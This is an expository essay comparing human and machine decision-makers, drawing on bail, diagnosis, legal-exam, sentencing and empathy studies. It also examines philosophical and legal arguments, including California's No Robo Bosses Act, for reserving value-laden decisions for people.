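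*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimates that re-ranking every defendant by risk could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no more missed dates. In the New York records, there are about 112 missed dates and 264 people in jail for every 1,000 defendants. Re-ranking would therefore prevent up to about 28 of those missed dates, or keep up to about 111 of those people out of jail. Because re-ranking means releasing some defendants whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved, using similar defendants who had gone free. The gains remained substantial even under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges might know that the records left out.

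The same study tested for broken legs. The researchers trained another program to predict the judges' decisions rather than the defendants' behavior. Whenever a judge departed from this prediction, something outside the records must have influenced her. If it was useful knowledge, the judges should have done better than the program that predicted their decisions. The program did much better, so the departures were mostly noise, as we assumed in the algebra above.

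No judge used the program in the study. Kleinberg and colleagues presented their figures as the size of the possible gain, and expected judges to treat such a tool as advice and sometimes ignore it. They also warned against applying the result to sentencing, where a judge considers deterrence, retribution and remorse as well as the chance of another crime.

Even in release decisions, a judge may care about things besides the forecast. For example, she may choose to be lenient towards the young, which is not a prediction mistake. To allow for this, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, tested whether each of the 25 busiest judges could have made her decisions with accurate forecasts, given any consistent preferences and any private information. At least 20 per cent of the judges could not have. These judges reacted too little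 to the difference between low-risk and high-risk defendants.

The test only works if some facts affect the forecast but not the preferences. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several versions of this assumption. In one, judges' preferences could vary with a person's race and age, but criminal record could affect decisions only through the forecast. A judge who thinks that people with long records deserve jail regardless of risk would break that assumption and might look like a poor forecaster. If the results are sound, they suggest dividing the work by who is deciding as well as by the kind of decision. A statistical rule did at least as well as the judges who made systematic mistakes, under a range of assumptions about how bad a missed court date is compared with needless jail. The data gave no such reason to bring in a rule for the other judges. All these cases predate 2019, when New York changed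 its bail law.

The missing outcomes can distort the program as well as the comparison. A program trained on released defendants may rate Black defendants as riskier than white defendants who would behave the same way, even if it isn't given anyone's race. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the near-random assignment of New York's judges to correct for the missing outcomes. Their corrected programs removed this discrimination and predicted more accurately. Kleinberg and colleagues had reported that re-ranking could reduce racial disparities in jailing, but a program can send fewer Black defendants to jail than judges do and still overrate the risk of those it sends.

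### Doctors, lawyers and language models

The programs in these older studies produced a single number from a fixed set of facts. Language models can read a case file, request more information and write an answer, so researchers can now compare them with professionals on much more of the job.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025), a prominent comparison of this sort from Microsoft, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or program began with a short description of the patient, asked questions, ordered tests at listed prices and then named a disease. Microsoft's system has a language model play a panel of doctors, one of whom looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis while another watches the cost. Running on OpenAI's o3 model, it got about 80 per cent of diagnoses right. Twenty-one practising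 doctors from Britain and the United States averaged 20 per cent, and their tests cost more.

Critics objected to the conditions. Microsoft had barred the doctors from consulting search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as doctors do when a case puzzles them. The doctors were generalists, and many of the cases would normally have gone to specialists. The journal also chooses rare or instructive cases, so the exercise could not show how often the system would suspect an exotic disease in someone with an ordinary cold. Even a low error rate matters when a disease is rare. If one patient in 10,000 has it, and a program wrongly suspects it in 1 per cent of the others, the program raises about 100 false alarms for each real case.

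Others doubt that a hospital can learn much from AI beating doctors on such tests. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, accept that AI has done well at reading medical images, such as photographs of skin cancers. But those tasks are self-contained, and AI has had its clearest successes where doctors already made the fewest errors. Doctors' error rates in visual specialties are only 1 or 2 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent in many other fields.

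Sokol and colleagues also describe ways a test can make the machine look better than it is. Some researchers let a program use a laboratory result from the moment a nurse takes the sample, although in a hospital the result would arrive later. Others have it assess a patient from a single set of readings. A patient who is recovering and one who is getting worse may have identical readings at noon, and the program will then give both the same forecast, even if one could go home and the other will soon need intensive care.

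Some newer comparisons are closer to ordinary practice. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave an OpenAI model the records of fewer than 80 real patients, picked at random from a Boston emergency department. From the brief notes available at triage, the model named the right diagnosis or a very close one in about two-thirds of cases. Two senior doctors who read the same notes did so in about half. Picking patients at random addresses the complaint about rare diseases. But the doctors had only text to work from, as a language model always does, whereas emergency doctors almost always see the patient.

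The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden measured what happened to patients after screening. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard one, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, a program scored each scan for risk, and usually only one radiologist read those with lower scores. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, included the number of cancers found between one screening and the next, many of which an earlier scan might have caught. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists had far fewer scans to read when they used the program. Because the radiologists and the program worked together, the trial does not show what either would have done alone. The hospitals let the program decide how much human attention each scan needed.

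Legal work has no later outcome that shows whether a decision was right, as a later cancer can after screening. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports how three language models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90. In the written part, the models got 72 per cent of the facts right on average, but their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40 per cent of the time. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores only show what models could do in 2025. The examiners also noticed that the best answers looked so much like real judicial documents that a non-expert might have thought a professional had written them. This may remain true of newer models, and a contest judged by laypeople could reward that appearance.

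### Decisions without an agreed answer

If applied consistently, this view covers value-laden decisions too. Researchers have compared language models with judges, a newspaper ethicist and crisis counsellors, and the models did better in several of these comparisons. Each result depends heavily on what the researchers chose to measure.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas the judges had shown the opposite pattern. Law students given the same case had decided more like the model. Posner and Saran could not find a prompt that made the model decide like a judge.

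The experiment measured which features changed the decision, not whether the decision was right. GPT-4o did better if a judge's duty is to apply precedent, but the judges may have done better if a good judge also notices when precedent would treat somebody unjustly. A *Washington Post* column, reproduced in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, similarly describes the judges as fallible or wise, and possibly both.

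In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran used a case with a more definite answer, in which the court had to decide which state's law governed the damages from a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, whereas 61 federal judges had reached it 52 per cent of the time. "Correct" here means the result that legal doctrine calls for, which is a reasonable test where the law supplies a fixed rule. Some versions of the case had a flexible standard instead, which leaves a judge more room to differ. Posner does not conclude that courts should hand cases over to language models, and in a lecture covered by the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he argued that they were unlikely to replace judges soon.

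The right answer is even less definite in sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares the sentences that three families of models and 123 retired judges gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. To estimate accuracy, the researchers used the judges' average sentence as the benchmark, though they acknowledged that it might not be the right one.

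Consistency and closeness to the judges' average both have some value, since two people who did the same thing should not get very different sentences because their cases went to different courtrooms. But neither makes a sentence right. A program that gave every offender ten years would be perfectly consistent, and if judges as a group are too harsh on some kinds of offender, a program that matches their average is too harsh by the same amount. In bail cases, a formula's consistency helped because it made forecasts more accurate, which anyone could check against who turned up in court, but nobody can check a sentence that way.

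A model's distance from the average human answer can also be misleading. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that three leading models of 2025 differed from that average by about 20 to 24 percentage points on a set of legal questions. This was about as far as the typical person, who differed by 21 to 23 points. But a legal system has many judges, and their individual leanings partly cancel out. If every court consulted the same model, its leaning would affect every case.

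Studies of moral advice use readers' opinions in place of a right answer. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on readers' dilemmas with the advice the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gave in The Ethicist, his *New York Times* column. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure how good the advice seemed, and raters may prefer advice because it is wise, or because it is clear, tactful and close to what they already believed. A columnist who tells a reader something unwelcome but true could therefore be rated lower. The researchers did not follow anyone who took the advice to see how things turned out.

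*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), by Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, compared written replies to people who described painful or happy experiences. Some replies came from a language model, some from ordinary people the researchers had selected for their good answers, and some from trained crisis-line workers. Raters found the model's replies more compassionate, even when they knew which were the model's. But the raters were onlookers, and much of the point of compassion is to make the recipient feel understood. A person in distress may judge a sympathetic message differently.

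*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. A language model wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive and felt better after reading them. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care, rather than only understanding of the problem. In some of the studies, participants could choose between a quick AI reply and a much slower human one, and many preferred to wait.

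The two sets of findings are compatible. In the first, the model's wording was good enough to outweigh any harm done by its label. In the second, the wording was the same, so only the label could make a difference. But together they cast doubt on whether a contest between people and machines can be neutral. A cancer diagnosis is equally accurate whoever makes it, so a hospital can compare doctors and programs without telling the judges which is which. But if sympathy is valuable partly because another person gave it, a blind comparison leaves out part of what it should measure.

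Someone who judges by results could count the recipient's preference for a human as one of the results. People would then often keep the job of consoling each other, because recipients think they do it better. This works only if recipients know who is writing. Study participants who wrongly believed that a person had written to them also got the benefit, so a company that cared only about measured comfort would have a reason to lie about who wrote the message.

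### How automation changes the human's work

All these comparisons except the Swedish trial treat the person and the machine as separate, with fixed abilities. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study how people work with automated systems, challenged that assumption in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for the Fitts list. Dekker and Woods argued that when a machine takes over a task, it also changes the person's other tasks and creates new work and new ways to fail. A pilot with an autopilot spends less time flying and more time working out what the autopilot is doing. In their view, designers should therefore ask how to make the machine work well with people, instead of who does what.

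Giving the easy cases to a machine changes the measured accuracy of the person who keeps the hard ones. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans and gets 99 per cent of the 900 easy ones and 80 per cent of the 100 hard ones right, for an overall accuracy of 97.1 per cent. If the hospital gives the easy scans to a program, her accuracy falls to 80 per cent, although she is no worse at her job. She may then improve because she has more time for each hard scan, or get worse because she no longer sees enough ordinary scans to recognise what is unusual. The hospital might have based its decision on the 97.1 per cent figure, which measured her accuracy on a mix of scans she no longer reads.

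Office work is changing in a similar way. The Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* points out that AI agents greatly increase the amount of work people must direct and review. It cites an eight-month study of an American technology company, where productivity surged but employees suffered mental fatigue, burnout and weaker decision-making. Comparing one employee with one agent on a single task would not measure these effects.

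Defenders of the Fitts list reply that the 1951 report anticipated the problem. It warns that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill at flying by hand, and that people may not manage to take over when a machine they have been watching breaks down. The defenders also complain that an appeal to teamwork doesn't help a designer decide whether to automate a particular function. One of them, Gavan Lintern, argued that researchers cannot drop the question of who does what if they want engineers to take them seriously.

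The view can be modified to meet the objection if researchers compare whole working arrangements rather than a person against a machine. The Swedish trial did this, so its result includes any change, predicted or not, in how the radiologists worked once a program had ranked their scans. But such trials are slow and expensive, and they can miss skills that fade over a decade. If a trial ran long enough to detect that loss, hospitals would probably have stopped using the program years before the results came out.

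## Keeping value-laden decisions for people

Some writers want people to keep certain decisions however well machines perform, because they think what matters most about those decisions depends on who makes them. A contest between a person and a machine cannot measure that. These writers give at least four reasons, often all together. The reasons apply to different decisions, and a more capable machine would undermine only some of them.

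### Facts for machines, values for people

Schneier uses chess to illustrate his distinction between fact-based and judgment-based decisions. People were the best players until the computer Deep Blue beat the best of them in the 1990s. For a while afterwards, a good player with a good computer could beat either alone, but now, according to Schneier on Security, the best computer wins. Schneier expects computers to overtake people at many other fact-based tasks. He doesn't expect this for immigration policy, which has no single right answer, or for a dispute between someone who wants to play music and a neighbour who wants quiet. Once people have worked out the rules, machines might apply them and hand the hard cases back to people.

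The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, make a similar division more exact. Let *x* be an action, *θ* an unknown state of the world and *u*(*x*, *θ*) the payoff, meaning how good the result of that action is in that state. A program studies the evidence *s* and gives each state a probability. The best action is then the one that maximises

Σ *P*(*θ* | *s*) × *u*(*x*, *θ*)

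where the sum runs over all the possible states. Textbook decision theory takes the payoffs as known. Agrawal and colleagues assume instead that a person has to work them out, at some cost in time and effort, and they call this work judgment.

Their example is a bank that must approve or block a card payment. With invented figures, the payoffs might look like this:

| | Payment is genuine | Payment is fraudulent |
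|---|---|---|
| Approve | $0 | −$180 |
| Block | −$20 | $0 |

If the probability of fraud is *p*, the bank loses 180*p* on average by approving the payment and 20(1 − *p*) by blocking it. It should therefore block the payment when *p* is above 10 per cent.

The $20 is the bank's estimate of the harm done by blocking a genuine payment, which a fraud forecast does not provide. It has to cover the embarrassment of a customer whose card fails in a restaurant, and the business the bank loses if he moves his account. A second bank might think of customers stranded abroad without cash and put the harm at $60. It should then block a payment only when the chance of fraud is above 25 per cent. The two banks can therefore act differently on the same forecast, like the two judges in the release hearing.

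Better prediction would make this disagreement matter less. If the program always identified fraudulent payments correctly, both banks would block those and approve the rest, and nobody would need to settle whether a wrongly blocked card costs $20 or $60. But this is only because the banks agree on what to do once the facts are certain. Two voters might agree on exactly how many people would arrive under an immigration policy and what they would earn, and still disagree about whether to adopt it.

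A more capable machine might also learn the payoffs. Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can do the judging, reasoning that AI had no way, beyond rudimentary experiments, to work out what people value. A program that had studied thousands of complaints and closed accounts might now estimate the cost of a blocked card better than the bank's managers can. Keith Douglas, commenting on the Schneier on Security post, asked whether the line it draws amounts to "we're better at this", and pointed out that people used to think the same about grandmaster chess. If the line does rest on skill, it would disappear once machines became good enough.

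The case for keeping value-laden decisions for people is stronger as a claim about authority than as a claim about ability. A pollster who could correctly predict every election would still have no right to appoint the winners, because votes count as the voters' own decision, not as evidence of some further fact. Similarly, a program might predict what a town would decide about late-night music, but it would not be entitled to make that decision, however much it improved.

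However, this argument leaves people with less authority than it seems to. People set the payoffs, but a bank can do that once and then let the program block millions of cards. The argument also leaves open which people should set them. In radiology, Agrawal and colleagues ask whether the specialist who reads the scan is the best person to judge what a biopsy is worth, or whether someone later in the process should. Some critics also deny that facts and values can be separated this cleanly.

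### Decisions a computer ought not to make

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wanted to reserve more for people than the payoffs. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. He was dismayed when people confided in it and when some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated therapy. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer, and thought the answer was nothing. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum replied that this was the wrong question, because some work, including a judge's and a psychiatrist's, ought not to go to a computer even if the computer could do it.

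He contrasted deciding with choosing. He used "deciding" to mean calculation, which a programmer can automate once somebody has specified the goal and how to measure it. Choosing takes judgment, involves the goals themselves, and can weigh things that have no common unit, such as what an offender deserves and how far to show mercy. In these terms, the fraud program decides whether to block a card, while the person who concluded that the first bank had given too little weight to a stranded traveller was choosing.

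Weizenbaum wanted to leave choices to people because he thought human understanding comes from living a human life, with a body, a childhood, and other people to love and lose. A judge who sends someone to prison for ten years, for example, has some idea what it is like to live through ten years. He thought a computer might become very intelligent, but that its intelligence would be alien to human concerns because it would come from a different kind of existence. He found it obscene to use a computer as a therapist, since therapy depends on a relationship of respect, understanding and love.

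Weizenbaum already grants that a computer might do the job, so a better computer doesn't prove him wrong. But it does challenge what he wrote about understanding. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing about grief, and raters have found their replies more compassionate than those of crisis-line workers. Weizenbaum could answer that describing grief isn't the same as having grieved, but he would then have to explain why the difference matters when the advice is equally good.

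There is a plausible defence of keeping sentencing for people. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in "The Expressive Function of Punishment" (1965) that punishment differs from a penalty, such as a parking ticket, because it expresses condemnation. If so, it matters who is condemning. A judge can condemn an offender on behalf of a community to which they both belong, and it is hard to see how a program could, however fitting its sentences. This defence covers serious crimes but lets computers handle parking tickets, which may be about right. Weizenbaum's own contrast cannot separate serious crimes from parking tickets, because it distinguishes two ways of handling a question, not two kinds of question. For example, a tired judge can sentence a burglar by looking up the usual term, without choosing.

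### Someone to answer for the decision

If an official wrongly refuses a woman her unemployment benefit, she can demand his reasons, and perhaps an apology or his dismissal. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in "The responsibility gap" (2004) that when a learning machine makes a mistake, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

Matthias started from the principle that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they had control over it, which includes being able to know how it would behave. Someone usually has that control over an ordinary machine. The manufacturer is responsible for a faulty brake, for example, and the driver for ignoring a red light. But a system that goes on learning after it leaves the factory will come to behave in ways its programmers couldn't have foreseen, and its operators often can't read what it has learned or correct it in time. It would be unfair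 to blame the programmers or the operators, and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible in the traditional sense.

Lawmakers can fill part of the gap. Strict liability already makes companies pay for some harms they could not have prevented, and Australian drafters advise naming an official who is ultimately responsible for an automated decision. The woman then has someone to sue, but there may still be no one who weighed her evidence and can explain why it wasn't enough.

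Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals formally leaves the decision to a person. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) quotes a description of the plan, in which a tool reads the hearing transcript and other documents and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee reviews the recommendation and signs it if he agrees. If he disagrees, he revises it and the agency investigates the discrepancy. The aim is to cut the work on a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who spends five minutes on a case can sign the ruling, but if the claimant later asks for his reasons, he may have little to offer except the tool's analysis.

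Greater capability could make this problem worse, since the more a system works out for itself, the less its makers can foresee. Clear explanations from the machine would help the woman to appeal, but they would not make anyone take the blame for the decision. Matthias's responsibility gap would close only if the machine itself could be responsible. For that, it would presumably have to understand that it had wronged her and have something to lose.

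The argument also applies to questions of fact, such as whether someone worked last March, because a mistaken answer can wrong that person. A fixed formula, however, rarely creates a gap in responsibility, because the people who wrote it could have known what it would do. For example, Australians who received false Robodebt bills could trace them to officials who had approved income averaging.

### Decisions that shape one's own life

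John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person with reasonable common sense does best to arrange his life in his own way because it is his own, even if someone else could design a better one. Joseph Raz later described the autonomous person as part author of his life. If they are right, some decisions are valuable partly because the person who has to live with them makes them.

Suppose a program can predict which of two men a woman would be happier with in ten years. She could consider the forecast and then decide whom to marry, or she could promise beforehand to marry whichever man the program names. She might marry the same man either way, but if she had made the promise, she couldn't truthfully tell him that she chose him. Most husbands would mind that, and a more accurate program wouldn't change it.

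The philosopher Ruth Chang's work on hard choices offers a further reason to keep value-laden decisions for people. She argues that two options, such as a life in music and a life in accountancy, can be on a par. Neither is better, but they aren't equal, since a slightly higher salary in one would not decide the choice. In such a case there is no best answer for a machine to find. The person can commit herself to music, and on Chang's view that commitment gives her a reason she did not have before. A program could pick music for her, but it could not make that commitment on her behalf.

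Kozlovski objected that it would be absurd to ignore a correct answer merely because the matter is personal. Mill's argument can accommodate this, because making the choice oneself is only part of what makes such a decision good. If the forecast is that one of the men will turn violent, the woman should take it into account. Handing over a choice can also be a way of living one's own life, as when someone gladly lets her parents arrange her marriage. Mill's argument is therefore much stronger against a government or employer imposing a machine's choice on her than against her own decision to use a machine.

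It also does nothing for judges. A sentence shapes the offender's life, and the judge has no claim to be its author.

### Reserved decisions in law and diplomacy

Rules that reserve decisions for people predate most of the systems they now cover. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing any decision that involved an appraisal of human conduct on automatic processing of data describing someone's profile or personality. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, found that the law had had little practical effect, but the idea has spread. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States as having endorsed human review of important automated decisions, and the EU included a version of such review in Article 22 of its data protection regulation.

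California applied this idea to firing in the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on one must direct a person to corroborate the decision, using the system's data or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the decision, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also give the employee a written notice that includes a human contact. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

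Much depends on the word "primarily", which the act does not define, as National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out. An employer that reads a productivity score and then glances at a personnel file will probably claim to have relied on both. The act gives employees some protection against this. Once they show that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

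Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025. That bill also covered hiring and promotion, protected independent contractors and in most cases required notice before an employer used a system, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom objected to requiring notice for even the most innocuous tools and feared that limits on using customer ratings could stop companies from rewarding their best workers. The act now reserves for people the two decisions that hurt employees most directly, and a program may still reject a job applicant without breaking it.

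The act's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, gave two reasons for it, both reported in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). He warned that AI systems were prone to "errors, bias, and misjudgments", and he insisted that AI must remain a tool under human control. The first reason would no longer apply if a system became more accurate than managers. The act makes no exception for accurate systems, so in practice it follows the second. But the reviewer's task is mainly to check evidence. Suppose a warehouse system flags a picker whose productivity has halved and whose child is in hospital. The records confirm the drop, so the reviewer can corroborate the system's output. The act does not expressly require the reviewer to consider whether dismissal would be right. A humane manager may well consider it, and may call the system's output "incomplete", but a manager who does not consider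 it has probably still complied.

The act also does not apply where a union's collective agreement explicitly waives it and provides other protection from algorithmic management. This makes sense if the act is meant to protect workers from careless or unaccountable treatment, which a union might prevent by other means. Legislators who thought it inherently wrong for a machine to fire someone would probably not have allowed the exemption.

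The gravest decision that governments have publicly reserved for people is whether to use nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over it. This was a political commitment, not a treaty. It provided for no inspections, and Biden, who left office two months later, could not bind his successors. The two leaders also did not define control. A president with ten minutes to act on a computer's warning of incoming missiles would have control only in a weak sense.

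People who favour the commitment often mention Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. But his story is about a person outperforming a machine, so it would be a weaker argument if sensors improved. The need for someone to be answerable is a firmer reason. A mistaken decision to kill millions of people would wrong them terribly, and few would accept leaving the decision to a system whose conduct nobody was responsible for. Even so, a government that believed its machines were less likely than people to start a war by accident would have to decide how many lives it would risk to keep a person responsible.

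### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq considers whether people should have a general right to a human decision when the state hands out benefits or uses coercion. He finds no sufficient justification for one in accuracy, in people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, in the quality of the state's reasoning or in wider social effects.

Huq takes seriously the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official investigated and found the error. Huq argues that her case alone cannot justify giving everyone access to such an official, because reviewers also make mistakes and a rule has to work across all the cases it covers. Suppose a system decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. Human reviewers correct 200 of the errors but also overturn 3 per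 cent of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 285 errors and raises the total to 585. If they wrongly overturned only 1 per cent, the total would fall to 395. A right to review can therefore help or harm claimants as a group, depending on how many errors reviewers correct and how many they introduce, which legislators seldom know.

Huq cites as evidence the federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that the guidelines no longer bound judges, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. This shows that discretion brings inconsistency, but not that the sentences got worse, since consistent sentences can all be too harsh.

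His other example is less relevant here, because whether a water pipe is defective is a question of fact. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective pipes, but the city dropped it in 2018 under pressure from residents. It found far fewer after going back to human decisions, and Schneier would have kept the tool.

Huq also doubts that a human decider treats people with more dignity than a machine does. A claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who takes a dislike to her and decides her case in minutes. An impersonal machine might be less humiliating. He suspects that the wish for a human is partly habit, and that today's children may find machine decisions ordinary. Weizenbaum would have seen that as the danger, since people can get used to being treated badly.

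Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that respects due process, privacy and equality, in place of a right to a human decision. But he would not let machines make two kinds of decision. The first is decisions where nothing measurable tracks what is being decided. If no good measure of job performance exists, he writes, employers should abandon machine evaluation of those employees. For some jobs, that would go further than California has. The second is decisions that involve ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments. He therefore accepts the core of the view he seems to attack, that people should make value-laden decisions. He objects to extending it to high-volume forecasts, such as the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing.

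He confined machine decisions to matters with many past cases to learn from, which ruled out many trials. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* notes that the technology has changed dramatically since he published. A language model can now draft a ruling on a dispute unlike any before it, so this limit rules out far fewer decisions than it did in 2020. Reserving decisions for people therefore relies more on his exclusion for moral judgments, which doesn't depend on the technology.

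### Inconsistent people and the cost of keeping them

Another objection is that people are too erratic to be trusted with these decisions. One commenter on Schneier on Security remarked that people's answers to "What's the right thing to do here?" often depend on the weather, the traffic or whether they have had lunch. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that such arguments underrate the complexity of decisions about people, which involve special emotional and moral considerations.

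The reply is fair, but it does not excuse every inconsistency. If a judge gives one burglar two years in the morning and a similar burglar three years after lunch, the extra year reflects no moral consideration. But when one judge gives two years because she believes in rehabilitation and a colleague gives three because he believes in deterrence, they disagree about values, and a program that averaged their sentences would hide the disagreement without settling it. A court can reduce the first kind of inconsistency, for instance by having a program show each judge her own past sentences in similar cases before she passes a new one. It can leave the second kind to argument and appeal.

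A harder objection to answer is that human decisions leave some people worse off than the machine's would have. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that legislators become keener to require a human as the stakes rise, despite significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. If Kleinberg and colleagues' estimates for New York are right, a city that insists on unaided judges on principle might be jailing many people it could release without increasing missed court dates.

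Someone who wants people to settle only the questions of value can avoid most of these wrong outcomes by letting judges use the program's forecasts. Weizenbaum's followers, and those who insist on a decider who can answer for the result, have fewer ways to avoid them because they want a person to make the whole decision. They have to argue that having a person decide is worth some wrong outcomes, and the people who suffer those outcomes seldom hold the principle themselves.

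Letting those people choose for themselves works in some cases. One patient can accept the program's diagnosis while others insist on a doctor, since each takes the risk for herself. It works badly in court. If defendants could ask for a human judge only when the program recommended jail, the judge would never see the people the program had wrongly released, and she could only change decisions from jail to release, rightly or wrongly.

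## Whether facts and values can be separated within one decision

Agrawal and colleagues separate prediction from judgment. A court can use this distinction to decide which part of a decision to give a machine only if the machine's estimate doesn't depend on anyone's values. If it does, the court delegates those values along with the estimate, probably without noticing.

### How sure is sure enough

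In the 1950s, philosophers of science had a similar dispute about scientists. Most agreed that values affect which problems scientists study, and that scientists have biases. Defenders of value-free science replied that scientists choose a problem before the science begins, and that a biased scientist is doing the job badly. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) offered an argument that he thought this reply could not refute.

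Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's examples were a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison and a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. A scientist should demand much more evidence before calling the drug safe than before passing the buckles, and the reason is moral. Rudner saw the same judgment in statistics. A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when there is nothing to find, and must choose that level because the data can't determine it.

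Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests on a batch of polio vaccine give a 99.9 per cent chance that it contains no active virus. A vet might use it on a pet monkey while a doctor refuses to give it to a child. If the laboratory declares the batch safe or unsafe, it will serve one of them badly. It should report the 99.9 per cent and let the vet and the doctor each decide how much risk to take.

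Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that stating that the probability is 99.9 per cent means accepting a hypothesis about the probability, which also requires enough evidence. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept those hypotheses either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view doesn't seem to match scientific practice, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without giving a probability for them.

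A risk program comes closer to Jeffrey's ideal than most scientists did in 1956, because it can give a figure for each case and leave someone else to set the threshold. Rudner's objection still applies, because the program's developers had to decide when they had tested it enough to put its figures before a judge, and they should test a program that helps to jail people more thoroughly than one that chooses advertisements. But slightly hasty testing may move an estimate by only a point or two, which matters only for defendants close to the threshold. If values entered in no other way, Jeffrey's division would be good enough for most purposes.

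Values can also enter when people record the evidence. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, traces how philosophers came to doubt that even the weighing of evidence was free of values. Her own best-known example, from 2000, concerns rats exposed to dioxin. Pathologists who examined the same slides of the rats' livers disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting a doubtful slide as cancerous risks needless regulation, while counting it as harmless risks people's health. Court clerks face similar judgements. If a clerk records a defendant who arrived two hours late as having missed the hearing, a program trained on the records will learn to predict lateness as well as flight.

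Researchers face Rudner's problem again when they interpret a computer program's results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which teams tried to predict how people's lives would turn out and scored poorly. Policymakers who wrongly conclude from this that lives are hard to predict may give up useful ways of directing help, while those who wrongly conclude that lives are easy to predict may waste public money on programs that harm the people they were meant to benefit. The number of poor scores researchers should require before concluding that lives are hard to predict therefore depends partly on which mistake is worse.

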